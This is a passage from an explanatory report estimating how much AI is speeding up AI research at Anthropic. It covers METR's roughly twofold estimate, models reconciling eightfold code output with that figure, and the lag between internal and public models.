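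That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficult the test tasks are give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic may also have had a slow stretch before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison.

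METR judged overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The judgement also draws on other evidence, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of the judgement on trust.

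METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup now, and accounted for less in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

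Many people had expected less. Before METR's report, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only about 1.15 times as fast.

### Whether Amdahl's law explains the difference

Amdahl's law alone doesn't explain why eight times as much code goes with only twice as much progress. Under the law, researchers who spend half their time coding and do that half eight times as fast finish the whole job 1.8 times as fast. But Anthropic measured how much code its engineers produce, not how quickly they write it. Suppose every project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and each takes half the time. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code, as METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) points out. Anthropic's engineers must therefore be writing a lot of code that they wouldn't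 have written before.

Kwa's main model allows for this by letting extra code partly make up for a shortage of other work. A researcher's output is

*q*^*β* *o*^(1 − *β*),

where *q* is the amount of code, *o* is the amount of other work, and *β* is the share of time that coding took before AI. If *β* is a half and AI helps only with code, eight times the code makes a researcher √8, or 2.8, times as productive. Research also needs chips for experiments. With a weight of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which Kwa takes from another researcher, it would run 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8, times as fast.

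AI-written code may also use more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a wide margin of error. If the same is true at Anthropic, researchers are about twice as productive, and research runs 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents make researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

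Some of the extra code is also of little use. Kwa has seen colleagues build a tool to draw a project's dependencies, or redo all its statistics for a single check. In a METR (2026) survey, people who use AI at work typically reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the opposite direction, from METR's doubling to the productivity it would require. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, then to double overall progress, methods have to improve faster by a factor of

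2 + *c*/*m*,

where *c* and *m* are the amounts that compute and methods used to contribute. The factor is 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as methods, and 3 if it contributed the same. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3. Because experiments need chips as well as people, the speed-up of researchers has to be roughly the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. It may be about 10 by now, since the easiest improvements have gone. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12.

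By Cotra's reasoning, an eightfold increase in code is too small to explain a doubling in the pace of progress. If methods improve 1.8 times as fast and compute grows as before, overall progress is only 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. But the code figure dates from the second quarter, and Anthropic's models had improved by October. AI also helps with work other than coding, and the true speedup in progress may be less than twofold.

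The figures of eight and two differ mostly because they measure different things. Amdahl's law also describes some of what is happening. Anthropic reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, and an experiment that takes an hour to set up may still have to wait for chips.

METR's figure also doesn't measure how quickly developers retrain their models. Companies release new versions in the same model line about three times as often as they did until mid-2025. If progress is only twice as fast, each release brings about two thirds as much improvement as before, so part of the increase comes from dividing progress into smaller steps.

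The doubling has come mainly from AI helping people, since AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That would be good evidence that the fixed waits in a retraining cycle don't yet hold a company back, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

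### The gap between internal and public models

Those waits may not matter much, partly because a company can use a checkpoint for its own research before the public gets it. If internal use requires only data collection, training and automated evaluation, a post-training update takes 20 days today instead of 36, and a full retrain takes 121 instead of 137. With full automation, a post-training update takes 6 days instead of 10, and a full retrain takes 35 instead of 39.

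Slower public testing has little effect on a company's internal progress. Even waiting 60 days before using a new model for research would delay superintelligence by only an estimated 126 days.

Anthropic's staff were using Claude Mythos Preview for research by March 2026. *Beware delaying public deployment*, written in mid-2026, says the company had kept Mythos from the public for "4 months and counting". Brinton's comparison put the best internal model about 5 points ahead of the best public one. Anthropic's published scores rose by 9.5 points in the roughly five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. At that rate, if Brinton used the same index, the best public model was about two and a half months behind the best internal one.

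Outsiders who see only public models can also misjudge the trend. Mowshowitz writes that, from those models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is hard to maintain given the newer internal models, which raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

*Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively recommends against holding back a model unless the company also slows its AI research, because otherwise the gap grows. At the recent pace, the gap would grow by about 2 points for each month of delay. Like Patel's proposal, the recommendation is weaker for a model with a dangerous skill that safeguards can't yet contain.

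The public also learns late how much AI is speeding up research. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier, may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
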